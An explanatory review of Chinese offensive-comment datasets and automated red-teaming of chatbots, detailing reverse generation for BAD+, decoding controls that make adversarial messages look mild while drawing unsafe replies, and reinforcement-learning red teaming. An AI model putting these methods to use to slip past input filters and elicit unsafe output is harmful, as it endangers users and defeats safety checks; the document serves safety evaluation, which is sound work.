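The team worked in six rounds. At first the classifier was right only 58% of the time and tended to call everything inoffensive, with most of its scores between 0.2 and 0.5. The team chose comments from that range for annotation because correcting them would improve the classifier most. After the third round its performance stabilised, and the team took more of the high-scoring comments. The team saves about nine-tenths of the labelling for a bin of comments, but only if the bin passes.

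The 5,323 test comments were labelled more carefully than the training data. Three people labelled each comment, and the majority decided. Their kappa of 0.819 measures agreement only on the test comments, so it is not evidence about the quality of the training labels.

### How many wrong labels can a bin hold?

In an accepted bin of 1,000 comments, the annotator checks 100, finds at most ten wrong labels and corrects them. If the other 900 have the same error rate, up to 90 wrong labels remain. The sample may also, by chance, contain proportionally fewer errors than the rest of the bin. A bin with 150 wrong labels would still pass about 9% of the time, and at least 140 of those labels would remain wrong.

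*SAFECONV* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a later Chinese project, set a stricter limit on errors. Three people annotated each of its 160,000 dialogues, in batches of 10,000. One of the researchers checked 100 dialogues from each batch and sent the batch back if more than 5% contained an error. These checks covered human labels, whereas COLD's sampling was often the only human check on a machine's labels.

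The kind of error matters as much as the number, because a classifier's mistakes tend to cluster in the kinds of comment it classifies poorly. Suppose a bin of 1,000 comments, all labelled offensive, includes 80 that oppose prejudice. The bin would probably still pass, with most of those 80 wrong labels uncorrected. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that unchecked labels add noise, and invite users of COLD to relabel the training data.

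### Why comments against prejudice fool the detector

The detector trained on COLD classified 81% of the test comments correctly. It caught 85% of the offensive comments, and 72% of the comments it flagged were offensive. Baidu's commercial text filter, the next best, had an accuracy of 63% and caught only 22% of the offensive comments. Matching against a list of 14,000 sensitive words had an accuracy of 54%.

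Accuracy varied greatly with the type of comment:

| Type of comment | Number in test set | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks a group | 1,819 | 85.5 |
| Attacks an individual | 288 | 79.5 |
| Opposes prejudice | 668 | 38.3 |
| Other inoffensive comment | 2,548 | 89.3 |

Comments that oppose prejudice make up about a fifth of the inoffensive comments but cause 60% of the false alarms. A moderator who relied on this detector would often silence people who oppose prejudice.

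An invented comment of this type might read, "People here look down on anyone from the countryside, and that's unfair." Like an offensive comment, it names a group and describes contempt for it, but the last words reject that contempt. Deng and colleagues found that many of the comments their detector misclassified first acknowledge a prejudice and then reject it. They think the detector focuses on the first half. Noise from the loop can't be the whole explanation, because a detector trained on translated English comments was 37% accurate on this type, which was no better.

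Deng and colleagues also prompted five Chinese language models with comments from COLD and used their detector to classify the responses. CPM-Generate, a general text generator, produced offensive text in 32.1% of cases, and the dialogue model EVA did so in 10.8%. Comments against prejudice led to offensive text more often than other inoffensive comments did.

To find out why, the team gave CPM-Generate 927 short prompts that combined group names with simple statements. Statements of liking for a group led to offensive text 49% of the time, statements of dislike 76%, and the same statements of dislike with "not" added 75%. A comment that names a group and mentions hatred in order to condemn it can therefore lead the model to produce offensive text much as a hateful comment does.

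The figures for comments against prejudice need some caution, because they come from the same detector that misreads such comments. If a model continues one by discussing discrimination sensibly, the detector may well mark the continuation as offensive. People also judged the output for 100 prompts and found 31% of CPM-Generate's text offensive, which supports the overall figure. Their results were not reported separately for comments against prejudice, so the true rate for those may be lower than the detector's figure.

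### How well COLD carries over to other text

COLD contains comments without the conversations around them, which limits its use for chatbots. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested a COLD-trained detector on their Chinese dialogues, and it scored an F1 of 32.3% on unsafe responses. Random labels scored 25.8%, and a detector trained on the dialogues themselves scored 74.6%. The two detectors differ partly because the dialogue dataset also counts harmful suggestions and remarks in which speakers belittle themselves as unsafe.

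Classifiers are also less accurate on comments from other platforms and times. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, trained a newer model on COLD and tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms. They report 84.2% accuracy on COLD's own test set, although their error counts imply 81.7%. Accuracy fell to 70.8% on Weibo, 65.2% on Xiaohongshu, 61.8% on Zhihu and 59.2% on Tieba. COLD's comments came from Weibo and Zhihu, so accuracy fell even on the platforms that supplied the training data.

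Accuracy overstates the trained model's performance on Xiaohongshu, because a detector that called every comment there inoffensive would have been right 66.4% of the time. The model caught only 24 of 168 offensive comments, and most of those it missed were implicit insults, which use irony or metaphor instead of abusive words. Some of the apparent errors on the four platforms are doubtful because the annotators agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.55). When Ren and colleagues audited 192 disagreements between the model and the labels, they attributed 59% to the model, called 22% borderline and found that the label was wrong in 18%.

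Their remedy is a modern form of the loop. They collected comments that the model had misclassified with either high confidence (at least 0.85) or low confidence (0.60 or less), and chose 100 per platform. They used 320 of these 400 for further training and the rest for validation. F1 on offensive comments rose on every platform, and more than doubled on Xiaohongshu, from 0.216 to 0.473. Training on 320 randomly chosen comments made the model worse than before.

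The gain came with more false alarms, which lowered overall accuracy on Weibo and Xiaohongshu. The method also requires people to label more than 400 comments, because someone has to judge a comment before knowing whether the model got it wrong. Even so, the experiment shows a weakness in COLD's procedure. Confident mistakes were among the most useful examples for retraining, but COLD can add such mistakes to the training set uncorrected when a bin passes its 10% check.

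## How does reverse generation produce adversarial dialogues?

BAD relied on crowdworkers to think of messages that would draw bad replies. Reverse generation uses a language model instead, and starts from the reply. Given "Sounds good, have a safe trip!", the model writes a message that could have come before it. The user might be flying to Lisbon on Friday, or he might have had six beers and be about to drive home. Only the message about the beers is useful in a safety test, so the method also needs a way to recognise such messages and make them more common.

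Zhang, Cheng and colleagues developed the method in 2022 on three English chatbots, Blender, DialoGPT and Plato2. They used it to extend BAD into BAD+, a dataset of 122,692 contexts.

### Scoring a context by the replies it draws

For a context $c$ and a set $R$ of responses sampled from one chatbot, the formula for the unsafe share is

$$\text{induction success rate} = \frac{\sum_{r \in R} \text{unsafe}(c, r)}{|R|}$$

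where $\text{unsafe}(c, r)$ is 1 if the response $r$ is unsafe as a reply to $c$, and 0 otherwise. The chatbot drew each token (a word or piece of a word) from its ten likeliest candidates, so its ten responses to a context varied.

Two classifiers decide whether a response is unsafe. Perspective API scores the response, without its context, on eight attributes such as insult and threat. The response fails if any score exceeds 0.5. The other classifier, which the makers of BAD trained, also takes the context as input and labels the response safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it passes both.

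Suppose Perspective flags replies 2 and 7 out of ten, and the BAD classifier flags replies 2, 5 and 9. Four of the ten replies fail at least one check, so the induction success rate is 40%. Requiring a reply to pass both classifiers catches more unsafe replies than either classifier alone, but it also includes both classifiers' false alarms.

Ten replies give only a rough estimate of a context's true rate. At a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points, and a context with a true rate of 40% will reach 50% about 37% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem for BAD+ by requiring a rate of at least 50% from each of the three chatbots. A context with a true rate of 40% on each would pass that test about 5% of the time.

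Classifier errors are harder to deal with. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 context–response pairs from BAD+ by hand, they found 86% of the safety labels correct. Errors tend to cluster, so a harmless context can collect five false alarms in ten replies, which would be very rare if errors were random. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective can be biased against minorities. If it flags the name of a group, ten harmless replies that repeat the name could give a context a rate of 100%.

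The score would probably also miss the drunk driver example. Perspective would detect only a friendly goodbye, and a detector trained on BAD missed many such cases in DiaSafety. A message that reliably elicits dangerous but pleasantly worded advice may therefore get a low induction success rate and never enter the dataset.

Testers will soon be unable to calculate this exact rate for new chatbots because it relies on Perspective API. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the API will shut down after 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for evaluating language models. Testers will still be able to use the contexts in BAD+, but they will have to replace Perspective API, one of the two classifiers, so their rates won't be strictly comparable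 with those from 2022.

### Why a mild message can work better than an insult

Before generating anything, Zhang and colleagues looked for properties that make a context inductive, meaning likely to draw unsafe responses. They used Perspective to score each context's toxicity from 0 to 1, and sorted the contexts into 12 categories. Six of these come from Perspective: identity attack, insult, profanity, threat, sexually explicit and flirtation. If at least one of the six scores reaches 0.5, the context goes in the category with the highest score. Otherwise, a separate topic classifier assigns it to drugs, politics, religion, medical, NSFW ("not safe for work") or none.

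More toxic contexts generally had higher induction success rates, but the rate also depended on the category. Insults were more toxic than threats on average, yet they drew fewer unsafe responses from all three chatbots. One published insult, with a toxicity of 0.71, drew unsafe replies 10% to 20% of the time. A cheerful proposal to go and poke people with sticks, with a toxicity of 0.28, drew them 90% to 100% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots usually denied or accepted an insult without retaliating, but tended to go along with a threatening proposal.

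This matters when building a test, because a filter on users' messages will catch many toxic contexts before they reach the chatbot. The proposal about the sticks is more likely to get through. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted to control the category of the contexts they generated, and to lower toxicity while raising the induction success rate.

### Training a model to write the earlier message

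An ordinary chatbot learns to predict the response from the context. A reverse model trains on the same pairs in the opposite order, so it learns to predict the context from the response. The words inside each message keep their normal order. *LEDOM* (2025) reverses the word order too, using a language model that predicts text backwards, and warns that such models may bypass safety mechanisms designed for left-to-right generation.

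For a response $r$ and a context of $N$ tokens $c_1, \dots, c_N$, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(c_t \mid r, c_{<t})$$

where $c_{<t}$ stands for the context tokens before position $t$. The loss is the average negative log-probability of each correct token, given the response and the part of the context already written. The response's own tokens do not count, since the model only has to read them.

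If the model gives the correct tokens in a three-token context probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is (2.30 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3 = 1.46, using natural logarithms. If further training raises the probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.00.

The model learns to write adversarial contexts because its training examples are adversarial, not because the formula includes anything about safety. For BAD+, Zhang and colleagues trained it only on contexts that had already reached an induction success rate of at least 50% on each of the three chatbots. If the same model were trained on conversations about holidays, it would probably generate a context about travel for the response "have a safe trip".

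The reverse model started as a medium-sized DialoGPT with 355 million parameters, and training took about three hours on one graphics processor. Given a response, the model generates a context one token at a time. It uses nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. This excludes very unlikely tokens but still allows one response to produce many contexts.

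Zhang and colleagues also expected the responses to make the generated contexts more varied. In direct generation, the model starts every context from the same special start token, whereas a reverse model starts each one from a different response. A reply about hospitals will tend to produce a different context from a reply about football.

### Asking for a category

Zhang and colleagues specify the subject of the message to be generated by appending a category name, in square brackets, to the response. During training, this is the category of the context that follows, so the model learns to associate the name with that kind of message. During generation, the developer chooses the name. For example, given the response "That sounds like a good plan", the model might generate a message about stopping a prescription if the category is "medical", or about an election if it is "politics".

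The team also tried soft prompts, which replace a written name such as "medical" with a string of learned numbers. The written name worked better, perhaps because the training set contained fewer than 100 medical contexts. A pretrained model has already learned what "medical" means, but a soft prompt has to be learned from those few examples.

Choosing responses that suit the target category also helps. With responses of all kinds, only 0.3% of the generated contexts were medical. Using responses to medical contexts raised the share to 5%, and adding the category name raised it to 19%. Most of the contexts were still not medical, so a classifier had to sort them afterwards.

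### Lowering toxicity and raising induction at the same time

To control the other two properties, Zhang and colleagues change the probabilities of the next token while the model is writing. This needs three models. $P_\theta$ is the ordinary reverse model. $P_\gamma$ is a reverse model trained only on contexts with a toxicity above 0.5. $P_\varphi$ is a plain language model that predicts the context without seeing any response. The published rule is

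$$\tilde{P}(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r) \propto P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r) \left(\frac{P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}{P_\gamma(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{P_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}{P_\varphi(c_t \mid c_{<t})}\right)^{\beta}$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". The program calculates the right-hand side for every candidate token and then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The developer sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by hand, and setting either to zero turns off the corresponding control.

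The fraction with exponent $\alpha$ lowers toxicity. If the toxic model gives a token a higher probability than the ordinary model does, the fraction is below 1 and the token becomes less likely. The fraction with exponent $\beta$ should raise the induction success rate by boosting tokens that are more likely when the model's input includes the response.

The table works through a choice between two neutral tokens, A and B, with both exponents set to 1.

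| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reverse model, $P_\theta$ | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Toxic reverse model, $P_\gamma$ | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plain language model, $P_\varphi$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Toxicity factor, $P_\theta / P_\gamma$ | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Induction factor, $P_\theta / P_\varphi$ | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Product of $P_\theta$ and both factors | 0.386 | 1.067 |
| Final probability | 0.27 | 0.73 |

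The ordinary model gave A the higher probability, but the controls make B more likely. Most of the change comes from the toxicity factor, which alone would give B a probability of 0.64, while the induction factor alone would give it only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues set both exponents to 2 in their trial, which would give B a probability of 0.92 here.

Large exponents can also lead the program to choose strange words. Suppose the reverse model gives a rare word a probability of 0.001 and the plain model gives it 0.00001. With $\beta = 2$ and toxicity control switched off, the rare word gets a weight of 10, while A and B get 0.44 and 0.71. The program would then choose the rare word despite its very low probability under the reverse model. Limiting the choice to tokens that are already plausible under $P_\theta$ would prevent this, but the formula does not require it. In Zhang and colleagues'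 trial, the two controls together had the intended effects but somewhat reduced fluency.

Neither fraction is unique to this method. *DExperts* (2021) describes a decoder that takes the difference between the scores of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model and adds it to a language model's scores for the next token. The scores are logarithmic, so subtracting them is equivalent to dividing probabilities. In reverse generation, the ordinary reverse model is both the base model and the expert, and the toxic model is the anti-expert.

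The induction factor has the same form as classifier-free guidance, which strengthens a prompt's influence by comparing a model's predictions with and without it. Here the response takes the place of the prompt. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) points out that a language model can naturally make both predictions, so a developer today might not need a separate $P_\varphi$.

### Why the induction factor should work

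The argument for the induction factor starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{P(c)}$$

The response is given before generation begins, so $P(r)$ is constant. Any context that increases $P(c \mid r) / P(c)$ therefore increases $P(r \mid c)$, the probability of getting that response to that context.

A model writes one token at a time, so the program has to apply the rule at each step. Applying Bayes' rule to a single token gives

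$$\frac{P(c_t \mid c_{<t}, r)}{P(c_t \mid c_{<t})} = \frac{P(r \mid c_{\le t})}{P(r \mid c_{<t})}$$

where $c_{\le t}$ includes the new token. The left-hand side is the induction factor, and the right-hand side is the change in the probability of the response when the token is added. In the table, writing B makes the response a third more likely (1.33), while writing A makes it about 14% less likely (0.86). Multiplying these changes over the whole context gives $P(r \mid c) / P(r)$, as Bayes' rule requires.

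The algebra so far shows only how to make one particular response $r$ more likely, while the induction success rate counts every unsafe response a chatbot might give. To connect the two, Zhang and colleagues assume that when $r$ is unsafe, a context that makes $r$ more likely also tends to have a higher induction success rate.

That is plausible for an openly abusive response, since a context that makes one insult likely will often make others likely, but it doesn't have to be true. Suppose one context produces the chosen response 1% of the time and other unsafe responses 9% of the time, while another produces the chosen response only 0.5% of the time but other unsafe responses 60% of the time. The induction factor favours the first context, even though its overall rate of unsafe responses is 10% and the second's is 60.5%.

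Context-sensitive responses are a bigger problem. In the study's example, the reverse model starts from "I agree with that", which was unsafe because it endorsed a contemptuous remark about old people. Reverse generation discards that remark, so if the decoder only makes agreement more likely, it may produce any opinion that people readily agree with.

The derivation also assumes that $P_\theta$ and $P_\varphi$ are accurate and describe the same population of contexts. If $P_\varphi$ were trained on newspapers, for example, the factor would favour chatty words only because newspapers rarely use them. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which applies the same idea to image generators, warns that no guarantees hold when the underlying models fit the data poorly. Even with accurate models, adjusting each token separately does not exactly reproduce the intended distribution over whole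 messages. *Cola2* (2026) makes this point about a similar rule in a recent text generator.

These objections would be serious if developers used the generated contexts unchecked. But Zhang and colleagues tested each candidate for BAD+ on real chatbots and discarded those with low rates. A wrong assumption in the derivation would therefore mainly waste computing time, although this testing would not catch mistakes by the two classifiers.

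### How BAD grew into BAD+

Zhang and colleagues split BAD's conversations into single exchanges, each with one message from a worker and one reply from a chatbot. They had noticed that many turns had little to do with what came before. After removing repeated contexts, they had 38,472 pairs, and then worked through these steps:

| Step | Contexts |
|---|---:|
| Single exchanges taken from BAD | 38,472 |
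| Kept because at least half of the replies from each chatbot were unsafe | 14,302 |
| Generated from three new replies to each of these contexts | 42,906 |
| Kept after the same test on all three chatbots | 22,069 |
| Total, with the 14,302 originals | 36,371 |
| Added through category control | 86,321 |
| **BAD+** | **122,692** |

The team trained the reverse model on about 11,400 of the 14,302 contexts and split the rest between validation and testing. To generate new contexts, it went back to all 14,302 and randomly picked one of the ten replies each chatbot had given, whether safe or unsafe. The chatbots' average induction success rates on these contexts were 75% to 79%, so more than a fifth of the chosen replies were probably safe according to the classifiers. Even so, 51% of the new contexts passed the test. The team did not use the induction factor to generate them, so this result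 is due mostly to the training examples.

Three chatbots each generated ten replies to each of 42,906 contexts, nearly 1.3 million in total. Running a model took about an hour, but scoring the replies could take several days because Perspective limited the rate of requests.

The 36,371 contexts were very unevenly distributed across categories, with only 145 (0.4%) in the medical category. For each of the eight categories with fewer than 3,000 contexts, the team generated more using the category name and suitable responses. It filtered the new contexts first by whether they belonged to the requested category, then by whether they passed the 50% test on all three chatbots.

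| Category | Before | After | Generated contexts in the right category | Of those, highly inductive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical | 145 | 3,544 | 19% | 24% |
| Drugs | 302 | 12,605 | 38% | 44% |
| Profanity | 512 | 15,770 | 30% | 82% |
| NSFW | 985 | 4,287 | 16% | 35% |
| Religion | 1,066 | 4,897 | 25% | 24% |
| Politics | 1,713 | 7,289 | 38% | 29% |
| Sexually explicit | 1,792 | 22,684 | 45% | 87% |
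| Insult | 2,583 | 24,343 | 41% | 68% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of generated contexts that were usable, which was only 4.6% for the medical category and 39% for the sexually explicit one. At those rates, the 3,399 new medical contexts required roughly 75,000 attempts, while the 20,892 sexually explicit ones required about 53,000.

The final dataset is therefore bigger in every category but still unbalanced. Insults make up 19.8% of it and sexually explicit contexts 18.5%, while medical contexts make up 2.9%. The four categories that needed no extra generation are identity attack (9.7%), threat (5.9%), flirtation (4.0%) and "none" (2.7%). An overall score on BAD+ would mostly reflect how a chatbot handles abuse and sex, so a developer who wants equal coverage has to sample evenly across categories.

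Zhang and colleagues also grouped the contexts by wording and by meaning. One group consisted of intrusive questions beginning with "Do you", and another was about killing. Developers can use these groups to see what a chatbot handles badly. The groups also suggest that part of the dataset repeats a few ideas many times.

The released data also include responses. According to the code repository, *Reverse Generation*, Plato2 generated them. The reverse model wrote the contexts from replies by all three chatbots, so many of the released responses cannot be the ones it started from. This matters to anyone who wants to train a new reverse model on BAD+.

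### BAD+ is more toxic than BAD

Zhang and colleagues seem not to have used the toxicity control to make BAD+. Their account of the dataset, including the appendix on category control, describes basic reverse generation and category names but no adjustment for toxicity or induction. The repository is consistent with this reading, as it has separate programs for category control and for the other two controls.

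The mean toxicity score is 0.57 for BAD+ and 0.47 for the 14,302 contexts from BAD, so the added contexts average about 0.58. Category control probably explains much of the rise, because two-thirds of the added contexts were insults, profanity or sexually explicit messages, and a context enters one of those categories only if Perspective gives it a high score for that attribute.

BAD+ is therefore a poor example of the full method, whose toxicity control formula was meant to produce contexts that look mild but still draw unsafe responses, as the driver's message does. BAD+ contains some contexts like that, but a simple toxicity filter on users' messages would block many of the others. A developer who wants mild contexts could select those with low toxicity scores from BAD+, or generate new ones with $\alpha$ above zero.

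### Starting from harmful text that people have written

Zhang and colleagues started from unsafe chatbot responses, so they needed chatbots that often gave them. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests produce far fewer unsafe responses. *Safer-Instruct* (Shi, Chen and Zhao, 2023) avoided this problem by starting from harmful text that people had already written, such as hate speech from a research collection and posts from Reddit.

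The team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA as the reverse model, using ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model learned to predict the user's instruction from the chatbot's answer. The conversations covered ordinary subjects, so it learned to reconstruct instructions in general. It produced harmful instructions because the team then gave it harmful text as input. In BAD+, by contrast, the adversarial content came from the training contexts as well as the responses.

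Shi and colleagues also used a different filter. They used GPT-4 to flag instructions that were unsafe to answer and kept those, instead of measuring how often a chatbot failed. They then generated a new GPT-4 reply to each flagged instruction and kept only the replies that GPT-4 rated good. Of 22,217 starting texts, 10,254 led to a usable entry. The yield was 65% for hate speech but only 28% for self-harm, where many of the posts came from people describing their own distress.

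Each finished entry contains the instruction, the original harmful text as the reply to avoid, and a better reply. This is preference data, which developers use to train a model to favour one reply over another. One of the researchers who designed the method checked 200 entries and considered 97% of the instructions plausible queries, which is encouraging, though the check was not independent.

Asking GPT-4 takes much less effort than collecting 30 replies to every context, and it works even if the available chatbots behave well. But GPT-4 judges the context rather than the replies to it. The drunk driver's message is safe to answer as long as the reply tells him not to drive, so GPT-4 would probably have judged it harmless and the filter would have discarded it. An induction success rate could keep such a message, provided that the classifiers judging the replies recognised the cheerful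 reply as dangerous.

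## How well does reverse generation work compared with other methods?

When Zhang and colleagues built BAD+, 51% of the reverse model's first batch of contexts passed the test on all three chatbots, compared with 37% of the contexts written by BAD's crowdworkers.

The comparison is biased towards the model because the model learned only from human-written contexts that had already passed, and because the test left out the earlier turns of each conversation, which some of the workers' messages probably relied on. The result is good evidence that a model can cheaply produce more contexts like those that worked before, but weaker evidence that it is better than people at writing adversarial contexts.

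### What the controls changed

With the category name, 19% of the generated contexts were medical, compared with 3% to 10% for the learned soft prompts. Control over the category is useful because, as threats and insults showed, toxicity alone does not predict which contexts will work. Some rankings also varied by chatbot. Against Blender and Plato2, sexually explicit contexts did much better than threats, but the two did about equally well against DialoGPT, so a developer can't assume that the worst category for one chatbot will be the worst for another.

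To test the other two controls, Zhang and colleagues generated contexts with each exponent set to 0 (off) or 2 (on):

| Setting | Perplexity | Toxicity | Induction success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both off | 26.34 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Toxicity control only ($\alpha = 2$) | 37.85 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Induction control only ($\beta = 2$) | 30.58 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Both on | 43.04 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, here GPT-2 large. A perplexity of 26 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 26 equally likely options. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

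With both controls on, toxicity fell from 0.44 to 0.37 and the induction success rate rose from 0.63 to 0.72, as intended. The middle rows show that the induction control made contexts more toxic, whether or not the toxicity control was on. The toxicity control alone nearly halved toxicity and lowered the induction success rate by only one percentage point. A developer who mainly wants to know how a chatbot handles mild-looking messages should probably leave the induction control off.

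The cost is fluency, since perplexity rose from 26 to 43. Zhang and colleagues call this acceptable but report no human ratings of the text. Most of the increase comes from the toxicity control, though there is a reason to expect some from the induction control too. By Bayes' rule, when the toxicity control is off, the decoder favours whole contexts roughly in proportion to

$$P(c \mid r)\left(\frac{P(c \mid r)}{P(c)}\right)^{\beta} \propto P(c)\,P(r \mid c)^{1+\beta}$$

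$P(c)$ is high for text that people might plausibly write, and $P(r \mid c)$ is high for contexts that lead to the chosen reply. With $\beta = 2$, only $P(r \mid c)$ is cubed, so plausibility counts for less.

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) studied the same tension with ordinary factual questions. A search that considers only $P(r \mid c)$ tends to end in a nonsensical string of tokens that happens to produce the right answer. Their method also weights $P(c)$, in the same proportion as the formula above with $\beta = 0$. A reverse model writes a first question, and the program then proposes small edits that replace, insert or delete tokens. It tends to accept edits that raise the product of the two probabilities. On 371 question–answer pairs, this produced the most fluent questions of any method tested, although they made the answer slightly less likely than the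 original questions did. A safety team could edit adversarial contexts in this way to recover some of the lost fluency, but this would take much more computation per context.

### How direct generation works

The main automatic alternative in 2022 was the method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022). Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. One language model writes questions, the chatbot under test answers them, and a classifier picks out the harmful answers. This is direct generation, because the model that writes the questions isn't given a reply to work back from.

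The chatbot was a version of Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions. The classifier was a smaller Gopher model trained on BAD. Perez and colleagues compared four ways of getting questions:

| Method | How the model writes questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Continues a prompt that introduces a list of questions to ask someone | 3.7% of replies were offensive |
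| Few-shot | Continues the same prompt after reading five earlier questions, chosen with a preference for successful ones | More offensive replies, with similar variety |
| Supervised learning | Trains further on the zero-shot questions that succeeded | About as many offensive replies as few-shot, with less variety |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains by trial and error, with a reward for drawing offensive replies | Over 40% offensive replies at the most aggressive setting |

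Zero-shot questions cause failures at a low rate, but they are easy to generate, and half a million of them produced 18,444 failures. The prompt contained nothing harmful, and zero-shot generation needs no unsafe examples, whereas reverse generation needs both unsafe examples to learn from and replies to condition on.

A model trained by reinforcement learning can end up repeating one kind of question if it is rewarded only for success. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the model's original way of writing, and tried several strengths. With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot often answers badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the model was rewarded for repeating that question. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) calls this mode collapse and counts it as the method's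 main weakness. The headline rate of over 40% was therefore measured largely on variations of a single question. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those in BAD.

The generated questions were also milder than the human-written ones. The classifier rated 36% of BAD's opening questions offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Direct generation is therefore a good way to find failures that an ordinary user might trigger by accident.

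Direct generation adapts easily to other kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for questions about phone numbers and replaced the classifier with a simple pattern-matching program. Of 100,000 replies, 3,206 contained a phone number. Some of the numbers belonged to real people, and one was for a suicide hotline that the chatbot offered in the wrong context. A team using reverse generation would first need replies that contain phone numbers. *No Offense Taken* (2023) also reused the prompt for offensive questions, unchanged, in its own tests.

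### Does starting from a reply add variety?

Zhang and colleagues compared reverse generation with their own direct generator, using two measures of variety. Self-BLEU4 measures how closely each context resembles the most similar of 1,000 others, based on sequences of up to four words, and a lower score means more variety. Distinct4 is the number of different four-word sequences in the dataset divided by the total number of four-word sequences. For example, "Do you like big dogs" and "Do you like big cats" contain four such sequences, three of them different, so Distinct4 is 0.75.

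| | Self-BLEU4 (lower is better) | Distinct4 (higher is better) | New noun phrases in contexts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human contexts from BAD | 0.25 | 0.86 | – |
| Reverse generation | 0.26 | 0.79 | 53 |
| Direct generation | 0.29 | 0.66 | 16 |

The last column shows how many of the 100 noun phrases most likely to draw unsafe replies in each generated set are absent from the BAD contexts. Replies to reverse-generated contexts also contained more new phrases for Blender (39 against 22) and Plato2 (42 against 29), but DialoGPT's count hardly differed (37 against 36).

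Reverse generation outperforms the other methods on every measure, though the human contexts remain the most varied. The gap is small in Self-BLEU4 and substantial in Distinct4, but both measure variety of wording rather than of ideas.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained both generators only on identity attacks to test whether they could go beyond their training data. The reverse model produced contexts in more categories than the direct one, and a larger share of its output fell outside the training category. But it was given replies to contexts from those other categories as input, while the direct model started from the same token every time. The experiment therefore shows that a reverse model can generate contexts outside its training category when given suitable replies, but not that it would do so without them.

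The larger problem is the choice of baseline. Zhang and colleagues cite Perez and colleagues for direct generation, but their own baseline was a model that they had trained on BAD contexts and started from a special token. Such a model will tend to stay close to BAD. Perez and colleagues instead had Gopher continue a general prompt, which did not tie its output to BAD. When they made a similar count, 35 of the 100 phrases most likely to provoke offensive replies did not occur in any human message in BAD. The models and procedures differ, so 35 is not strictly comparable with 16 or 53, but it suggests that direct generation can do better than the baseline did.

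Zhang and colleagues also do not report how often each method's contexts led to unsafe replies, which is the measure that matters most to someone on a budget. Their results support the narrower claim that, among small models trained on the same adversarial data, conditioning on a reply gives more varied output.

### Starting from 128 examples

BAD+ started from 14,302 successful human contexts, more than most teams have. To test whether the method works with less data, Zhang and colleagues randomly picked 128 examples from BAD, whose contexts had an average induction success rate of 0.25. They trained a reverse model on these examples and generated 384 new contexts, three from each reply. The new contexts averaged 0.26 against DialoGPT-large, hardly better than the originals.

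The team then kept the new contexts that scored at least 0.3, removed duplicates, added the rest to the original 128 and trained the model again. After three repetitions, the team had more than 1,000 contexts with an average rate close to 0.5.

That is a useful result for a team with almost no data, but part of the rise may come from the filter. If every context had a true rate of 0.26 and received ten replies, about half would reach 0.3 by chance, and the recorded rates of that half would average 0.37. Real contexts also differ in their true rates, which would further raise the average of the contexts that pass the filter. Measuring the rate for everything the final model generated, before filtering, would be a clearer test.

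The trial also began with contexts that already worked a quarter of the time. If a current assistant failed on 1% of replies to each context, only about one context in 9,000 would reach three failures in ten replies. The first round would then produce nothing new to train on, and the team would need many more replies per context or a different source of harmful text.

### What the failure rates on BAD+ measure

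On BAD+, the average induction success rate is 80% for Blender, 78% for DialoGPT and 83% for Plato2. Zhang and colleagues take these rates as evidence of safety problems in all three chatbots. The chatbots certainly had such problems, but a context entered the dataset only if each of them had failed on it at least half the time, so the rates could hardly have been low.

The 128 examples roughly show how much the selection matters. Random contexts from BAD had an average rate of 25%, while those that passed the test averaged 75% for DialoGPT. The trial used a larger version of DialoGPT, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 50 percentage points.

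Chance in sampling also inflates the rates slightly. A context with a true rate of 40% is included only if its sampled replies happen to be worse than usual, which gives it a recorded rate of at least 50%. The published averages probably use the same ten replies that decided inclusion. If so, fresh replies would give lower averages.

Selection also affects comparisons with new chatbots. A fourth chatbot that is just as unsafe as Blender but has different weaknesses would get a better score on BAD+, because nobody chose the contexts for making it fail. The study does not test a chatbot that had no part in the selection, so it does not show how far the contexts transfer.

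None of this affects the results from before the filter. The 51% pass rate and the figures for the two controls describe what the reverse model produced, so they are better evidence for the method than the averages on the finished dataset.

### How much do the classifiers' mistakes matter?

The same two classifiers filtered the contexts and then measured how well the remaining ones worked. If the classifiers are wrong about a context, the measurement will contain the same error.

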